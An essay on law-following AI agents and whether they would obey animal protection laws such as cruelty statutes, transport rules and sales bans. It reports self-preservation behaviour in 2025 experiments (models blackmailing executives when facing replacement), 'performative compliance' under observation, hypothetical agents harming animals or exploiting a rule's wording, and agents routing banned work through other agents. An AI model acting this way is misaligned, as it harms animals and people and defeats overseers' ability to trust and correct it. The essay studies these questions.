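# Law-following AI and animal protection law

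## What law-following AI is and what animal protection laws require

Law-following AI (LFAI) is a proposal from legal scholars about how to build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks rather than only producing text. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders from the person it works for and would refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) also uses the term for a policy of requiring such agents in certain settings, and for the field of research behind both the design and the policy.

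Law-following AI was proposed with human life, liberty and the rule of law in mind. But many legal systems also protect animals, through laws on cruelty, transport, slaughter, food sales and hunting. AI agents can do work that these laws cover, such as planning livestock journeys or ordering a supermarket's eggs. An agent that obeys the law in general might therefore obey these laws too, even if no one has taught it to care about animals. That depends on how the proposal works and what the animal laws contain.

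### Loyal agents and henchmen

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, scheduling or operating equipment, towards a goal. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly in *Law-Following AI*, the law review article that sets out the proposal at length. Their definition is a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though they concede that this is almost certainly too demanding for a statute. They call the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts its principal, a term from the law that governs employees, brokers and other human agents.

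A loyal agent consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. The developer still has to choose what the agent does when an instruction, or a profitable shortcut, is illegal. A law-following agent refuses, while an AI henchman is just as loyal but obeys the law only when this serves its principal. A henchman can be cautious. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because getting stopped would be far worse than arriving later.

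Suppose a trucking company that hauls livestock for hire uses an AI agent to plan its routes, and a manager tells the agent to send a load of cattle on a 40-hour run across several US states with no rest stop. The federal Twenty-Eight Hour Law forbids this. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Animal Welfare*, an overview of US legislation, a carrier may not confine animals for more than 28 consecutive hours without unloading them for food, water and at least five hours' rest. The fine is $100 to $500 per violation.

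A law-following agent would decline to plan the run as ordered and would book the pens. It could still look for lawful savings. The owner of the cattle may ask for an extension to 36 hours, and the rule does not apply to vehicles in which the animals have food, water, space and a chance to rest. If an AI henchman put the chance of a penalty at one in fifty, it would calculate the expected cost of skipping the stop as at most $10 and send the truck on. A human dispatcher might reason the same way, but may also respect the law for its own sake or fear punishment personally. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment.

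In AI research, alignment means making AI systems keep to limits that people set. An intent-aligned agent does what its principal wants. A law-aligned agent does so within the limits of the law. A value-aligned agent also keeps to moral limits that go beyond the law, and in practice the developer usually chooses those limits. On the cattle run, an agent that is only intent-aligned keeps driving if its principal wants it to, while a law-aligned one stops before the twenty-eighth hour runs out. A value-aligned agent might object after twenty hours in July heat, even though the law still allows the drive. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls legal alignment a "critical lower bound" that other approaches can build on. How much that lower bound protects animals depends on the statutes.

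### Four kinds of animal protection law

The oldest and most familiar kind of animal protection law is the anti-cruelty statute, which makes it a crime to inflict unjustified suffering on animals or neglect them. In the United States these are mostly state laws, and many states modelled theirs on New York's 1867 law. *Anti-Cruelty*, a list of such statutes from the Animal Legal & Historical Center, summarises Georgia's provisions, which exclude fish and pests that people might exterminate. There, general cruelty is punishable by up to a year in jail and aggravated cruelty by up to five years. In England and Wales the maximum for causing unnecessary suffering has been five years' imprisonment since June 2021.

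Welfare regulations, such as the Twenty-Eight Hour Law, set standards in advance for housing, handling, transport, slaughter or research use. Unless an exception applies, compliance with the Twenty-Eight Hour Law depends on how long the animals are confined, rather than on how much they suffered, as in a typical cruelty charge. That should make it easy for a machine to follow. Other welfare rules require more judgement. The federal Animal Welfare Act, for instance, calls for experimental procedures that "minimize" pain and distress.

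A third group of laws bans the sale of certain products. California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, forbids selling products in the state if they come from veal calves, breeding pigs or egg-laying hens confined in ways the law classes as cruel. It also applies to producers elsewhere who want to sell in California, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in May 2023. Under a sales ban, a seller who has never been near the animal may still have a legal duty. These bans matter a great deal for AI agents because an agent can buy and sell products entirely by computer.

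Wildlife protection laws restrict killing, capturing, disturbing or trading wild animals. The US Lacey Act, as amended in 1981, makes it unlawful to trade in fish, wildlife or plants that someone took, possessed, transported or sold in violation of another law, including state, federal and tribal law. An AI agent buying reptile skins would therefore have to find out how and where the sellers got them and what rules applied there. Many conservation laws, though, protect species and habitats, and individual animals only incidentally.

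All four kinds of law place duties on people and their organisations. Georgia's cruelty law applies to "a person", the transport law to carriers, and the Animal Welfare Act to dealers, exhibitors and research facilities. The animal benefits from the duty but has none of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point at the start of their article, where they cite a New York court's 2014 remark that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

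AI agents, like the chimpanzees, currently have no legal duties. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan write that telling AIs to follow the law is, for now, a bit like telling cows to follow it, because the law imposes duties on persons and an AI agent is not one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the law-grounding problem. The proposal would solve it by making agents "legal actors", which owe duties whether or not they have rights.

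### Five questions to ask of each statute

Several steps lie between a statute that protects an animal and an AI agent that treats the animal as the statute requires. Five questions identify these steps, and an unfavorable answer to any of them can leave the animal no better off.

An animal protection statute may not cover an AI's act. The Twenty-Eight Hour Law binds carriers, their receivers, trustees and lessees, and the owners and masters of vessels, but not route-planning software. Read literally, the trucking company may break the law by skipping a required rest stop, but its AI agent does not, so instructing the agent to commit no violations of its own would make no difference. *Superintelligence and Law (2026)* suggests a way around this problem by treating an agent's actions as in practice either complying with the law or violating it, whatever the agent's legal status. Kolt and colleagues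 similarly describe agents that follow the rules that would apply to them if they were human. Even so, some offences require a mental state, such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. US law makes it a crime to "maliciously" cause the death of a wild free-roaming horse, for example, and it is not obvious what malice would be in software.

An animal protection law matters to a law-following AI only if it is among the laws the AI must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask agents to obey every law. They think it is much more important for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and they put central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) ahead of "more niche areas". They leave the list open. Anti-cruelty statutes arguably belong on it because they are criminal laws that carry prison terms. The rest-stop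 rule, which the government enforces by suing for a few hundred dollars, seems much closer to jaywalking. A developer who included only serious crimes could build an agent that would never help someone beat a cow but would plan the 40-hour run.

An AI that obeys the law perfectly gives animals only the protection the law already requires. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act does not cover farm animals, and the Humane Slaughter Act does not cover poultry. Some anti-cruelty statutes contain exemptions for farming, and Wolfson (1996) argued in *Beyond the Law* that a wave of state amendments had let the farming community define cruelty to farm animals. In Australia, the law allows battery cages for hens and tail docking without pain relief, as Bromberg, Parker and Coghlan (2024) note in *Animals in the machine*.

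*Helping and not Harming Animals with AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2024) separates intentional harms that are illegal or condemned, such as using AI to help kill endangered animals, from intentional harms that are legal or socially accepted, such as using it to fit farm animals into even smaller spaces. It also covers unintentional harms and the failure to bring about benefits that were possible. Law-following addresses illegal harms, and accidents where the law demands care, but it doesn't prevent AI from being used to confine animals in smaller spaces where that is legal.

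*Which place's law applies?* Some US states, including Florida and Ohio, have outlawed gestation crates, the narrow stalls that hold pregnant sows, but many others have not. An agent may run on servers in one state for a company in a second that owns pigs in a third. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the governing law could depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions are. Their examples do not include where an affected animal is. Under some of these choices, an agent could fully comply with the governing law without applying the law of the state where the pigs are kept.

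A law-following AI could follow the wording of a rule or the way people and authorities actually treat it, and the two differ wherever enforcement is weak. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach, and act on, radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, but note that some rules binding the executive branch of government are unlikely ever to come before a court. An animal welfare rule that nobody litigates would give an agent just as little basis for a prediction.

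They also doubt that agents should obey every law perfectly, partly because lawmakers adopt some rules without expecting full enforcement. The Institute for Law & AI's workshop likewise discussed the risks of "perfect enforcement", in which every breach of a rule is prevented or punished. For animals, the concern can instead be too little enforcement. If carriers routinely ignored the 28-hour limit and no official objected, an agent that copied them would do nothing for cattle, while one that followed the text would give the animals the rest that the statute requires.

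### How much has been written

As of December 2026, six web searches and two searches of a preprint archive found no work on whether law-following AI would apply existing animal protection statutes. These searches could have missed something, particularly in a field this young, but there is clearly no established literature on the question.

The closest work is *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals* (Parker and Coghlan, 2026), a conference abstract on AI in farming, vehicles, general-purpose chatbots and assistants, and tools designed for animals, such as those for conservation and veterinary care. Parker and Coghlan consider the law in these areas "absent or limited", so they propose a new ethical and legal framework, with animal-centred risk assessment and permanent institutions to represent animals. This is a reasonable response to gaps in the law, but it does not cover what an agent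 would do with existing statutes.

Other writing on AI and animals mostly documents how AI rules neglect animals. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) find in *AI Ethics Guidelines* that such guidelines rarely mention sentient animals, and that the European Union's AI Act does not mention animals. McLaughlin's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Artificial Intelligence and animal law*, reaches much the same view of proposed AI regulation. *AI and Animal Welfare*, an account of policy work in New Zealand, relates more closely to existing law. It describes AI systems that manage animals under essentially no welfare rules written for AI, and suggests filling the gap through the country's existing frameworks.

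Researchers also test AI models on animal ethics. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight (2026)* reviews several benchmarks, or standard tests, that score how models reason about animal welfare or respond to claims that animals matter less than humans. None of the benchmarks it describes tests whether a model knows or obeys an animal protection statute.

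## The law-following AI proposal and whether its duties would reach animals

Nobody seems to have applied law-following AI to animal statutes, so this section examines the proposal itself to see whether it would protect animals. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote with human victims in mind. In one of their two stories about AI henchmen, an agent extorts cryptocurrency from a teenager, and in the other, a team of military agents kills a presidential candidate. They mention animals mainly as a contrast, as beings that act but cannot break the law. Several of their arguments would still apply to a neglected dog about as well as to the teenager.

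### How the proposal developed

The idea began as a set of posts that O'Keefe collected in August 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter developed and modified it in their 2025 article for the *Fordham Law Review*.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose AI agents that follow the law in general, without a fixed set of legal commands built in. Earlier legal scholars tended to picture programmers translating a few laws into code, one at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues think this picture is out of date because language models can already read statutes in ordinary English, with some reliability, and search for the ones that apply.

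Programmers who could encode only a few laws would probably have left out those against animal cruelty. They would also have struggled to encode them, because cruelty statutes depend on words such as "unnecessary" and "unjustified". An agent that reads the law for itself could at least find these statutes and try to apply them.

How strictly an agent should follow the law is less settled. In a version posted online before publication, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that agents should be permitted to take some legal risk, so an agent could sometimes do things it judged possibly illegal. In the published article, they are only open to this. Whether a practice causes "unnecessary" suffering is often uncertain, so an agent permitted to take a lot of legal risk could go ahead with much treatment of animals that might be illegal.

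In August 2025, more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal and encourage further research on it. The Institute for Law & AI published the proceedings in May 2026. They mention animals as property, in a passage on argument graphs (diagrams of the steps in a legal argument) that uses the rules on who owns a wild animal as one example.

### Protection without duties, duties without rights

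O'Keefe and colleagues observe that modern law always imposes its duties on human beings. Even when it protects animals, it does so only "by imposing duties on humans". They argue that the law should start imposing some duties on AI agents.

O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the idea of a legal actor. An entity is a legal actor if the law treats some actions as the entity's own and places duties on it. A legal person, such as an adult or a company, has both rights and duties, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can have one without the other. The law already protects many beings and things while placing few or no duties on them. Their examples are children, comatose people, fetuses, future generations, corpses and features of the environment.

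That list omits animals, although animals such as dogs fit the explanation that comes with it. According to the paper, the law creates such a category when it recognises an interest worth protecting but the holder of the interest has little or no ability to reason about the rights of others and behave accordingly.

AI agents would be the reverse case. The law could give them duties even if it gave them no rights, because they can reason about a statute and change what they do. O'Keefe and colleagues take no position on whether an AI might have interests that deserve protection. They acknowledge that the historical precedent is ugly, because enslaved people had legal duties and no rights. They mention this for completeness and reject it as a model. They also concede that it may be hard to withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents matter to the economy and society.

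The symmetry shows that a machine could coherently have a legal duty for an animal's benefit, but not that anyone would create one. O'Keefe and colleagues write of AI agents "owing legal duties to persons", but their definition of a legal actor does not depend on who benefits from the duty.

One comparison in the law-following AI proposal extends easily to animals. When someone is stabbed, we blame the stabber and not the knife. But if the knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The same reasoning seems to cover an electric cattle prod that could recognise a beating and switch itself off.

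### Applying a statute that begins "a person who"

Under a simplified cruelty statute, a person who knowingly or negligently causes an animal unjustified suffering commits an offence. In a hypothetical case, a boarding kennel uses an AI agent to run its heating, feeding and staff rota. In January the owner tells the agent to cut the fuel bill. The agent turns off the heating overnight in a wing full of short-haired dogs, and by morning several have hypothermia.

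The owner is a person and may be guilty, depending on what the owner knew. The company that runs the kennel is also a legal person. The agent is neither a human nor a legal person, so the statute imposes no duty on it. This is the law-grounding problem, and O'Keefe compares two ways of solving it.

Under the fictive approach, an AI's act counts as illegal if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. A night manager who switched off the heating and left the dogs to freeze would very likely have committed the offence, so a law-following agent should refuse to do the same. This approach requires no new legislation. O'Keefe adds that people probably already mean something like this when they say an AI model infringed copyright, and that lawyers reason similarly about immunity. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, but one can still ask whether his acts would be unlawful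 if he were not.

Under the actual approach, lawmakers change the law so that the AI agent itself has the duty. The agent could then break the cruelty statute, just as the night manager could. O'Keefe prefers this approach, at least in some cases, mainly because AI agents may soon act in ways that no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once.

Suppose an AI agent runs the heating in 3,000 kennels. It calculates that lowering every thermostat by one degree will kill two or three more old dogs each winter, and does it anyway. No night manager has ever been in that position, and it is hard to say whether one who did this would be guilty of cruelty, or which dog would count as the victim.

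The fictive approach also fails for laws that apply only to AI. A legislature might require any automated system in charge of animals to alert a vet within an hour of detecting an injury. A human cannot break a rule that binds only automated systems, so asking how the law would apply to a human does not show what the AI must do.

O'Keefe's other main argument is about the rule that makes employers liable for civil wrongs their employees commit at work. The rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an AI agent without legal duties cannot commit one. This argument is probably less important for the dogs, since prosecutors enforce cruelty law, but it could matter to owners who want to sue the kennel.

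Neglect raises another difficulty that O'Keefe does not discuss. Failing to feed a dog is normally an offence only for its keeper, the person legally responsible for its care. The fictive approach puts an imaginary human in the agent's place, but someone has to decide which human. It could be a manager in charge of the whole wing or a contractor who looks after only the boiler, and the contractor might have no duty to notice that the dogs are hungry. Under the actual approach, lawmakers could settle this in the statute.

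The actual approach may serve animals worse because legislatures would first have to pass a law placing duties on AI agents. A general clause that gave AI agents every duty that binds "a person" would include the duties in cruelty statutes. But a legislature that extended its laws to AI agents one at a time might well start with fraud and computer crime and take a long time to reach animal cruelty. In the United States, where cruelty law is mostly state law, each state might have to act separately. In an ordinary case like the kennel's, the fictive approach gives the dogs the same protection sooner.

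Some newer work instead tries to identify the legal person behind the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap". For every act of an agent, the law must be able to establish which legal person the agent acted for, whether that person had the authority and capacity to do the act, and what rights and obligations follow. This is harder when agents pass authority to other agents, and existing technical protocols and legal processes cannot do it at the speed at which agents work. If they could, nobody would need to reinterpret "a person who", because the kennel company would be the person. Identifying the company would help a prosecutor afterwards but wouldn't by itself make the agent leave the heating on.

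### Which laws the agent would have to follow

An AI agent with legal duties might still not have a duty to obey animal cruelty laws. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with "central parts" of the criminal law and leave open which other laws agents should follow, because obeying literally every law may be too burdensome. But they also want the law to impose duties on AI agents "of similar breadth to the legal obligations applicable to humans", which could include animal cruelty laws.

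The broader statement clearly favours including the cruelty statute, which would bind a human night manager. O'Keefe and colleagues call it "manifestly unjust" for an AI agent to owe less than a human agent would in an analogous situation. By that standard, a kennel's dogs should not lose protection when software replaces the night manager.

The phrase "central parts" of the criminal law most naturally suggests murder, assault, theft and fraud. The article's stated aims concern human life and liberty, so a developer who used them to draw up a short list of laws could leave out animals without misreading the article.

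The authors also think the case for law-following AI is strongest when agents do the work of government officials, and they are unsure when private users should have to use such agents. The kennel and most farms are private. But public bodies inspect slaughterhouses, run dog pounds and manage wildlife, and an agent that refused an order to skip a legally required inspection could protect many animals at once.

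O'Keefe and colleagues focus on government because courts are a weak check on officials, who often have immunity, so they want to prevent illegal acts in advance. They describe their proposal as especially useful "where liability rules provide only a weak safeguard against serious harm". This reasoning is more helpful to animals than the focus on government is, because animal cruelty also fits that description. A dog cannot report an offence or sue, and the people who see what happens to it often work for whoever is responsible.

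According to the Institute for Law & AI, some participants at the workshop expected liability to give private companies enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted this, partly because insurers will pay many of the claims, and insurance against cyberattacks seems not to have improved security much. Insurers have even less reason to try to prevent suffering for which nobody will file a claim. So if animal suffering counts as serious harm, the case for including cruelty statutes on the list is stronger than the case for including many other criminal laws.

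Cage-size rules are a harder case. A rule that every laying hen must have a certain amount of floor space is a technical standard for one industry, and it may change every few years and differ between neighbouring states. It is a clear example of a "niche area" of law. Requiring every AI agent to keep track of all such rules would be the sort of burden that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about.

Few agents would ever need hen-cage rules, but they are central for an agent that runs an egg farm. Kolt and colleagues point out that legal rules depend on role and context, and suggest that developers could name the areas of law relevant to an agent's field in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. The egg-farm agent would need little effort to follow the cage rules, since it already works with measurements and would have one more limit to observe.

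The weakness of this solution is that someone has to write the instructions. The developer of a general-purpose agent has little reason to think of hens, and an egg company that wants more birds in its sheds may prefer to leave them out. Most developers would probably include a cruelty statute, because leaving out a crime with a long prison sentence would be awkward to defend. They would probably include cage-size rules only if a regulator or a customer insisted, or if the legislature made breaches a crime.

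As a modest step, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require developers to disclose which laws, if any, they instruct their agents to follow, along with any tests of how reliably the agents do so.

### What the agent knew, or should have known

The kennel statute's mental state element is that a person must cause suffering "knowingly or negligently." Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, every mental state except negligence requires a court to ask what was going on in the defendant's mind, and many people doubt that an AI has a mind.

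O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many of these mental states may be defined by their function. An intention, for example, is arguably largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, which a machine can have whether or not it feels anything. They also think lawmakers can choose whichever way of attributing mental states best protects society. Courts cannot observe human minds directly either, so they infer what people knew from the circumstances.

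One possible rule in the proposal is that an AI "knows" any information in its input. The rule might also cover information from its fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to particular uses, and anything that appears frequently in its original training data. Under this rule, if the kennel's thermometers sent the agent a reading of minus five at two in the morning, it knew how cold the wing was. It also knew that dogs can die of cold, because its training data would have contained many warnings about this. The argument from training data is weaker for animals about which people have written less. An agent running a crab tank might have been trained on few texts about whether crabs suffer, and those might disagree.

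The agent's written reasoning could also be evidence, since many models work through a problem in text before they act. If the agent wrote that the dogs would become dangerously cold and then switched off the heating, a court could fairly conclude that it knew of the danger. O'Keefe and colleagues caution that this text may not accurately reflect how a model reaches its decisions, so the lack of any mention of harm proves little. They hope that research on the inner workings of models will eventually help, and suggest that courts could weigh all the evidence together, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for the mental states of companies.

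The workshop's participants leaned towards a similar view. The Institute for Law & AI polled them on whether the law should look for a subject's real inner state or attribute whatever state best explains its behaviour. They split evenly on humans, but for AI systems most chose some version of the second option, though many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all. Under the second option, an agent that drained the water pipes in the dogs' wing to stop them bursting would count as knowing how cold the wing would get.

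O'Keefe and colleagues suspect that negligence may sometimes be harder to judge in an AI than intent, even though it depends on what a reasonable person would have done. The Institute for Law & AI reports a study that compared how humans and language models judge whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Human jurors tend to give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness, and the models showed the same bias.

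That could be a serious weakness where animals are concerned. If few kennels fit a low-temperature alarm, going without one looks reasonable, however cheap the alarm is and however many dogs it would save. On farms, where painful practices can be standard, an agent that judged this way would find very little negligent. Under another proposal discussed at the workshop, an AI would be considered unreasonable if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. This standard also requires only average care, which may be poor.

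The simplest option is to drop the mental-state requirement and consider only the act. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of making false or misleading statements to obtain property. An agent that never makes such statements to obtain property follows that law, whatever mental states it has or lacks. They suggest marking the AI version of the offence with an asterisk, as "deceptive business practice*", and perhaps limiting it to cases where a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

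This works well for the kennel. "Animal cruelty*" would mean causing unjustified suffering that the agent could have foreseen. An agent that turned off the heating in January would meet this definition, but one that served food the supplier had secretly contaminated would not.

Ignoring the mental state an offence requires works badly when that mental state is the main thing separating the crime from lawful conduct. False statements in business are undesirable whatever the motive, but slaughterhouses and vets legally kill animals every day. Suppose a statute forbids killing an animal "maliciously". An agent that ignored the word would have to refuse to draw up a slaughterhouse's shifts, while an agent that decided software cannot be malicious would have no offence left to avoid. Someone would have to write a version of the offence for AI. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the possibility of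 a separate criminal code for AI agents, with objective tests in place of mental states. There is some precedent for such rules. The Institute for Law & AI notes that European Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices cover systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so".

Requirements about mental state can also mean that nobody is guilty. The kennel's owner asked only for a smaller fuel bill and may have had no idea what the agent would do. The agent is not a person, so it can't be guilty either. The workshop proceedings recognise that an agent may use criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction, and that it would then be unfair to hold the human fully responsible. This is a good argument for agents that refuse to use such means, because a later prosecution may well fail.

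### Blame, rights and pretended obedience

Some critics think that giving duties to AI agents would distract attention from the companies that build them, a concern that the Institute for Law & AI says came up repeatedly at the workshop. A kennel company might readily blame the software in court.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the duties would not replace anyone else's. Developers and users would have their own obligation to ensure that their agents follow the law, and recognising that they have created a new kind of actor should give a more accurate picture of their responsibilities. Kolt and colleagues similarly insist that an AI's law-abiding design does not absolve its developer or user. This is a good reply as long as lawmakers create both sets of duties. Some proposals, however, would link them in a way that proves the critics right. The workshop discussed one under which the developer's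 standard of care would fall as the AI behaved more reasonably. If "reasonable" means in line with industry custom, an agent that treated animals as badly as the rest of the industry does would lower the standard of care for its developer.

Others at the workshop thought the proposal gives AI agents too few rights. A fair decision on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it rights to a lawyer and an appeal, and rights on which to base a defence. For example, an agent accused of cruelty might need to argue that an animal's pain was unavoidable. According to the proceedings, this "seems correct", but agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. These rights would weaken the symmetry with animals, since an agent accused of harming a dog would have a standing in court that the dog lacks.

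Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that the law already allows for a status between tool and person. Spain recognises *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality), which include investment funds and the communities of owners in apartment buildings. Each has its own tax number, can hold separate assets, and can face lawsuits and fines in its own name. The United Kingdom's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. A legislature could give AI agents a similar status, requiring each to have a pool of money to pay its fines and a regulator that approves it before use and can shut it down.

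These examples show that legal duties can work without legal personhood. They are less reassuring about compliance, because a Spanish fund or a British unit trust has human managers who read the rules and decide to follow them, while an AI agent would have to do that itself.

The legal part of the proposal is feasible, but nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI follow the law reliably, which Hernandez Delgado considers the real problem. An agent might only pretend to obey while someone is watching, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The main evidence comes from 2025 experiments by the AI company Anthropic, which put 16 leading models in simulated companies where they faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and their operator's. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive, and explicit instructions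 not to do so only partly helped.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents will not follow the law by default. Making agents follow any other limit developers might set is just as hard, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer another goal to the law. It is relevant to the claim that the law is an easier target, and Hernandez Delgado finds no technical argument for that claim in the article.

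Some more encouraging evidence comes from a study cited by Hernandez Delgado, in which eight models received 322 requests for help with breaking the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90 percent of them. But these requests were blatant, such as those for advice on targeting civilians. Requests for help with illegally harming animals may often look more like the kennel owner's, which mentioned neither dogs nor the law.

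Hernandez Delgado proposes a standard test of legal compliance that includes long and adversarial conversations, training that makes lawfulness part of how a model represents itself, and monitoring after release as remedies. Monitoring may be especially hard when the agent's actions affect animals, because animals can't complain and the person best placed to watch the agent in a kennel or on a farm is the agent's owner, who may be saving money from what it does.

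### The law as a lower bound

An agent that sincerely followed the law could still follow it too literally. Hernandez Delgado warns that an AI trained on the letter of a rule may look for the nearest strategy that the wording allows. If a rule sets the floor space for each hen but not the height, the agent might save money by lowering the roof. To avoid this, it would have to understand the rule's purpose, and Hernandez Delgado argues that working this out brings back the moral judgement that law-following was supposed to avoid. Cruelty statutes contain little that can be applied literally, because an agent cannot decide whether suffering is "unjustified" without some view of what would justify it.

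Kolt and colleagues describe the law as a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, but say it is not sufficient on its own because it contains only a small part of a community's values. They also note that legislators wrote existing laws for humans, and that acts that are harmless when people do them may be harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. They give the example of manipulating financial markets.

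Some farmers give their animals more space than the law requires, because they are generous, have old buildings, or have never calculated what they could save by giving less. A law-following AI agent whose only goal was to cut costs would have no reason to exceed the legal minimum. If thousands of farms used such an agent, nearly every animal could end up with only the minimum, and many would have less room than before even though the agent had broken no law.

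Limits that go beyond the law could prevent this. The Institute for Law & AI emphasizes law-following as an alternative to value-alignment, chiefly because it holds that elected legislatures have more right than companies to set the limits, while Kolt and colleagues emphasize it as an addition to other methods. If law-following replaced value-alignment, an agent on an egg farm would owe the hens nothing beyond what the statute requires. If the two were combined, the agent could keep to the legal minimum and also object to treatment that the statute allows.

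## Existing rules for AI models: company documents, the EU code and state laws

AI companies already write down how they want their models to behave, and some of these documents include instructions to respect the law. Companies can do this without waiting for legislatures to give AI agents legal duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also consider what those models might do illegally, under a European Union code of practice and statutes in California and New York. Only two of these texts mention animals in their own right, and both do so briefly.

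### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models, including those behind ChatGPT, should behave. It is partly a target, because OpenAI usually aims for behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rule called "Comply with applicable laws" from the start, but the wording has changed. In 2024, the rule was that the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. By February 2025, the assistant "must not engage in illegal activity", according to a summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In the October 2025 version, the assistant "should operate within applicable legal constraints" (OpenAI, 2025).

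All three wordings cover an agent that breaks the law itself. Only the first clearly covers an agent that helps a person break it, for instance by explaining how to train a dog for an illegal fight. The October 2025 version has a separate rule against giving detailed instructions for activities that are "illicit" or could harm people or property. Dogfighting is illegal in every US state, so that rule should apply to it, although it was probably not written with animals in mind.

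The Model Spec also ranks its rules. Nobody can override a root-level rule. OpenAI can vary a system-level rule for a particular product or type of user, but the developers who build on its models and their customers cannot. Developers' instructions rank below both kinds of rule, and users' instructions rank below developers'. In October 2025 the rule on obeying the law was at the system level. OpenAI could therefore cancel it, but neither the owner of the boarding kennel nor the company that sold the kennel its software could do so by telling the agent to ignore animal cruelty law.

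OpenAI has updated the document since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The stated purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz considers this change bad. It may be slightly better for animals, because the older text referred to physical harm "to people", while the law also forbids some physical harm to animals.

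Another change in the new version could be worse for animals. The October 2025 version had a root-level rule that an agent should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. Its examples included spending money, sending emails and deleting files, but a dog's death is also an irreversible side effect if the dog dies because the agent was saving fuel. OpenAI has now moved this rule to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The kennel owner who asked only for a lower bill has not overridden the rule, so the agent should still consider the dogs. If the owner added that losing a few old dogs was acceptable, the agent would have to rely on the rule about obeying the law.

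Mowshowitz also reports a new note that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, an agent that is not allowed to plan a 40-hour cattle journey should not hand the job to another agent that will.

The October 2025 rule only partly settles which place's law applies. OpenAI says the legal limits may depend on context, "such as the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". Suppose a manager in a state that allows gestation crates uses an agent to run a pig farm in Florida, which bans them. Florida's law covers the farm, but neither the developer nor the user is in Florida. The words "such as" allow an agent to consider the farm's location too, and a sensible agent would, but the text doesn't require it.

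### Refusing, reporting and lawful harm

OpenAI's models are supposed to respect the law but not enforce it. The October 2025 version of the company's Model Spec forbids them to adopt goals of their own, and its examples include whistleblowing and vigilantism. If an agent that keeps a stable's accounts found that nobody had bought feed for six weeks, it could refuse to invent feed receipts for an inspector and could raise the matter with the owner, but it could not call the inspector on its own initiative.

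OpenAI itself may refer users to the police after human review, but only for imminent threats of serious physical harm and other severe risks to public safety. A case involving starving horses would probably not qualify.

A model that reported every suspected offence would make many mistakes, and few people would want one in their homes. Still, a model that refuses to help but doesn't report the offence does less for the horses than it would for a human victim, who can go to the police.

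The Model Spec strongly favours helping with legal activities that cause harm. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant instead stresses that the user needs to justify the business ethically. A plan for a battery-cage egg farm, in a place where the cages are legal, seems to be the same kind of case. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. It reasons that a company that trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

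This is a respectable argument, and O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar one for preferring the law to a company's own values. It means that the Model Spec gives animals little protection beyond what the law gives them. OpenAI's "red line" principles begin with human safety and human rights, and the harms they list, such as torture, terrorism and child abuse, are harms to people.

Some of the Model Spec's safeguards are also based on the assumption that an agent does no harm by stopping. In the October 2025 version, a model that finds two root-level principles in conflict should default to inaction, and every task an agent takes on must have a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new task. This is sensible for an agent that books flights, but one that feeds 200 calves could cause neglect by stopping. A careful farm would arrange for a person or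 a simpler machine to take over the feeding.

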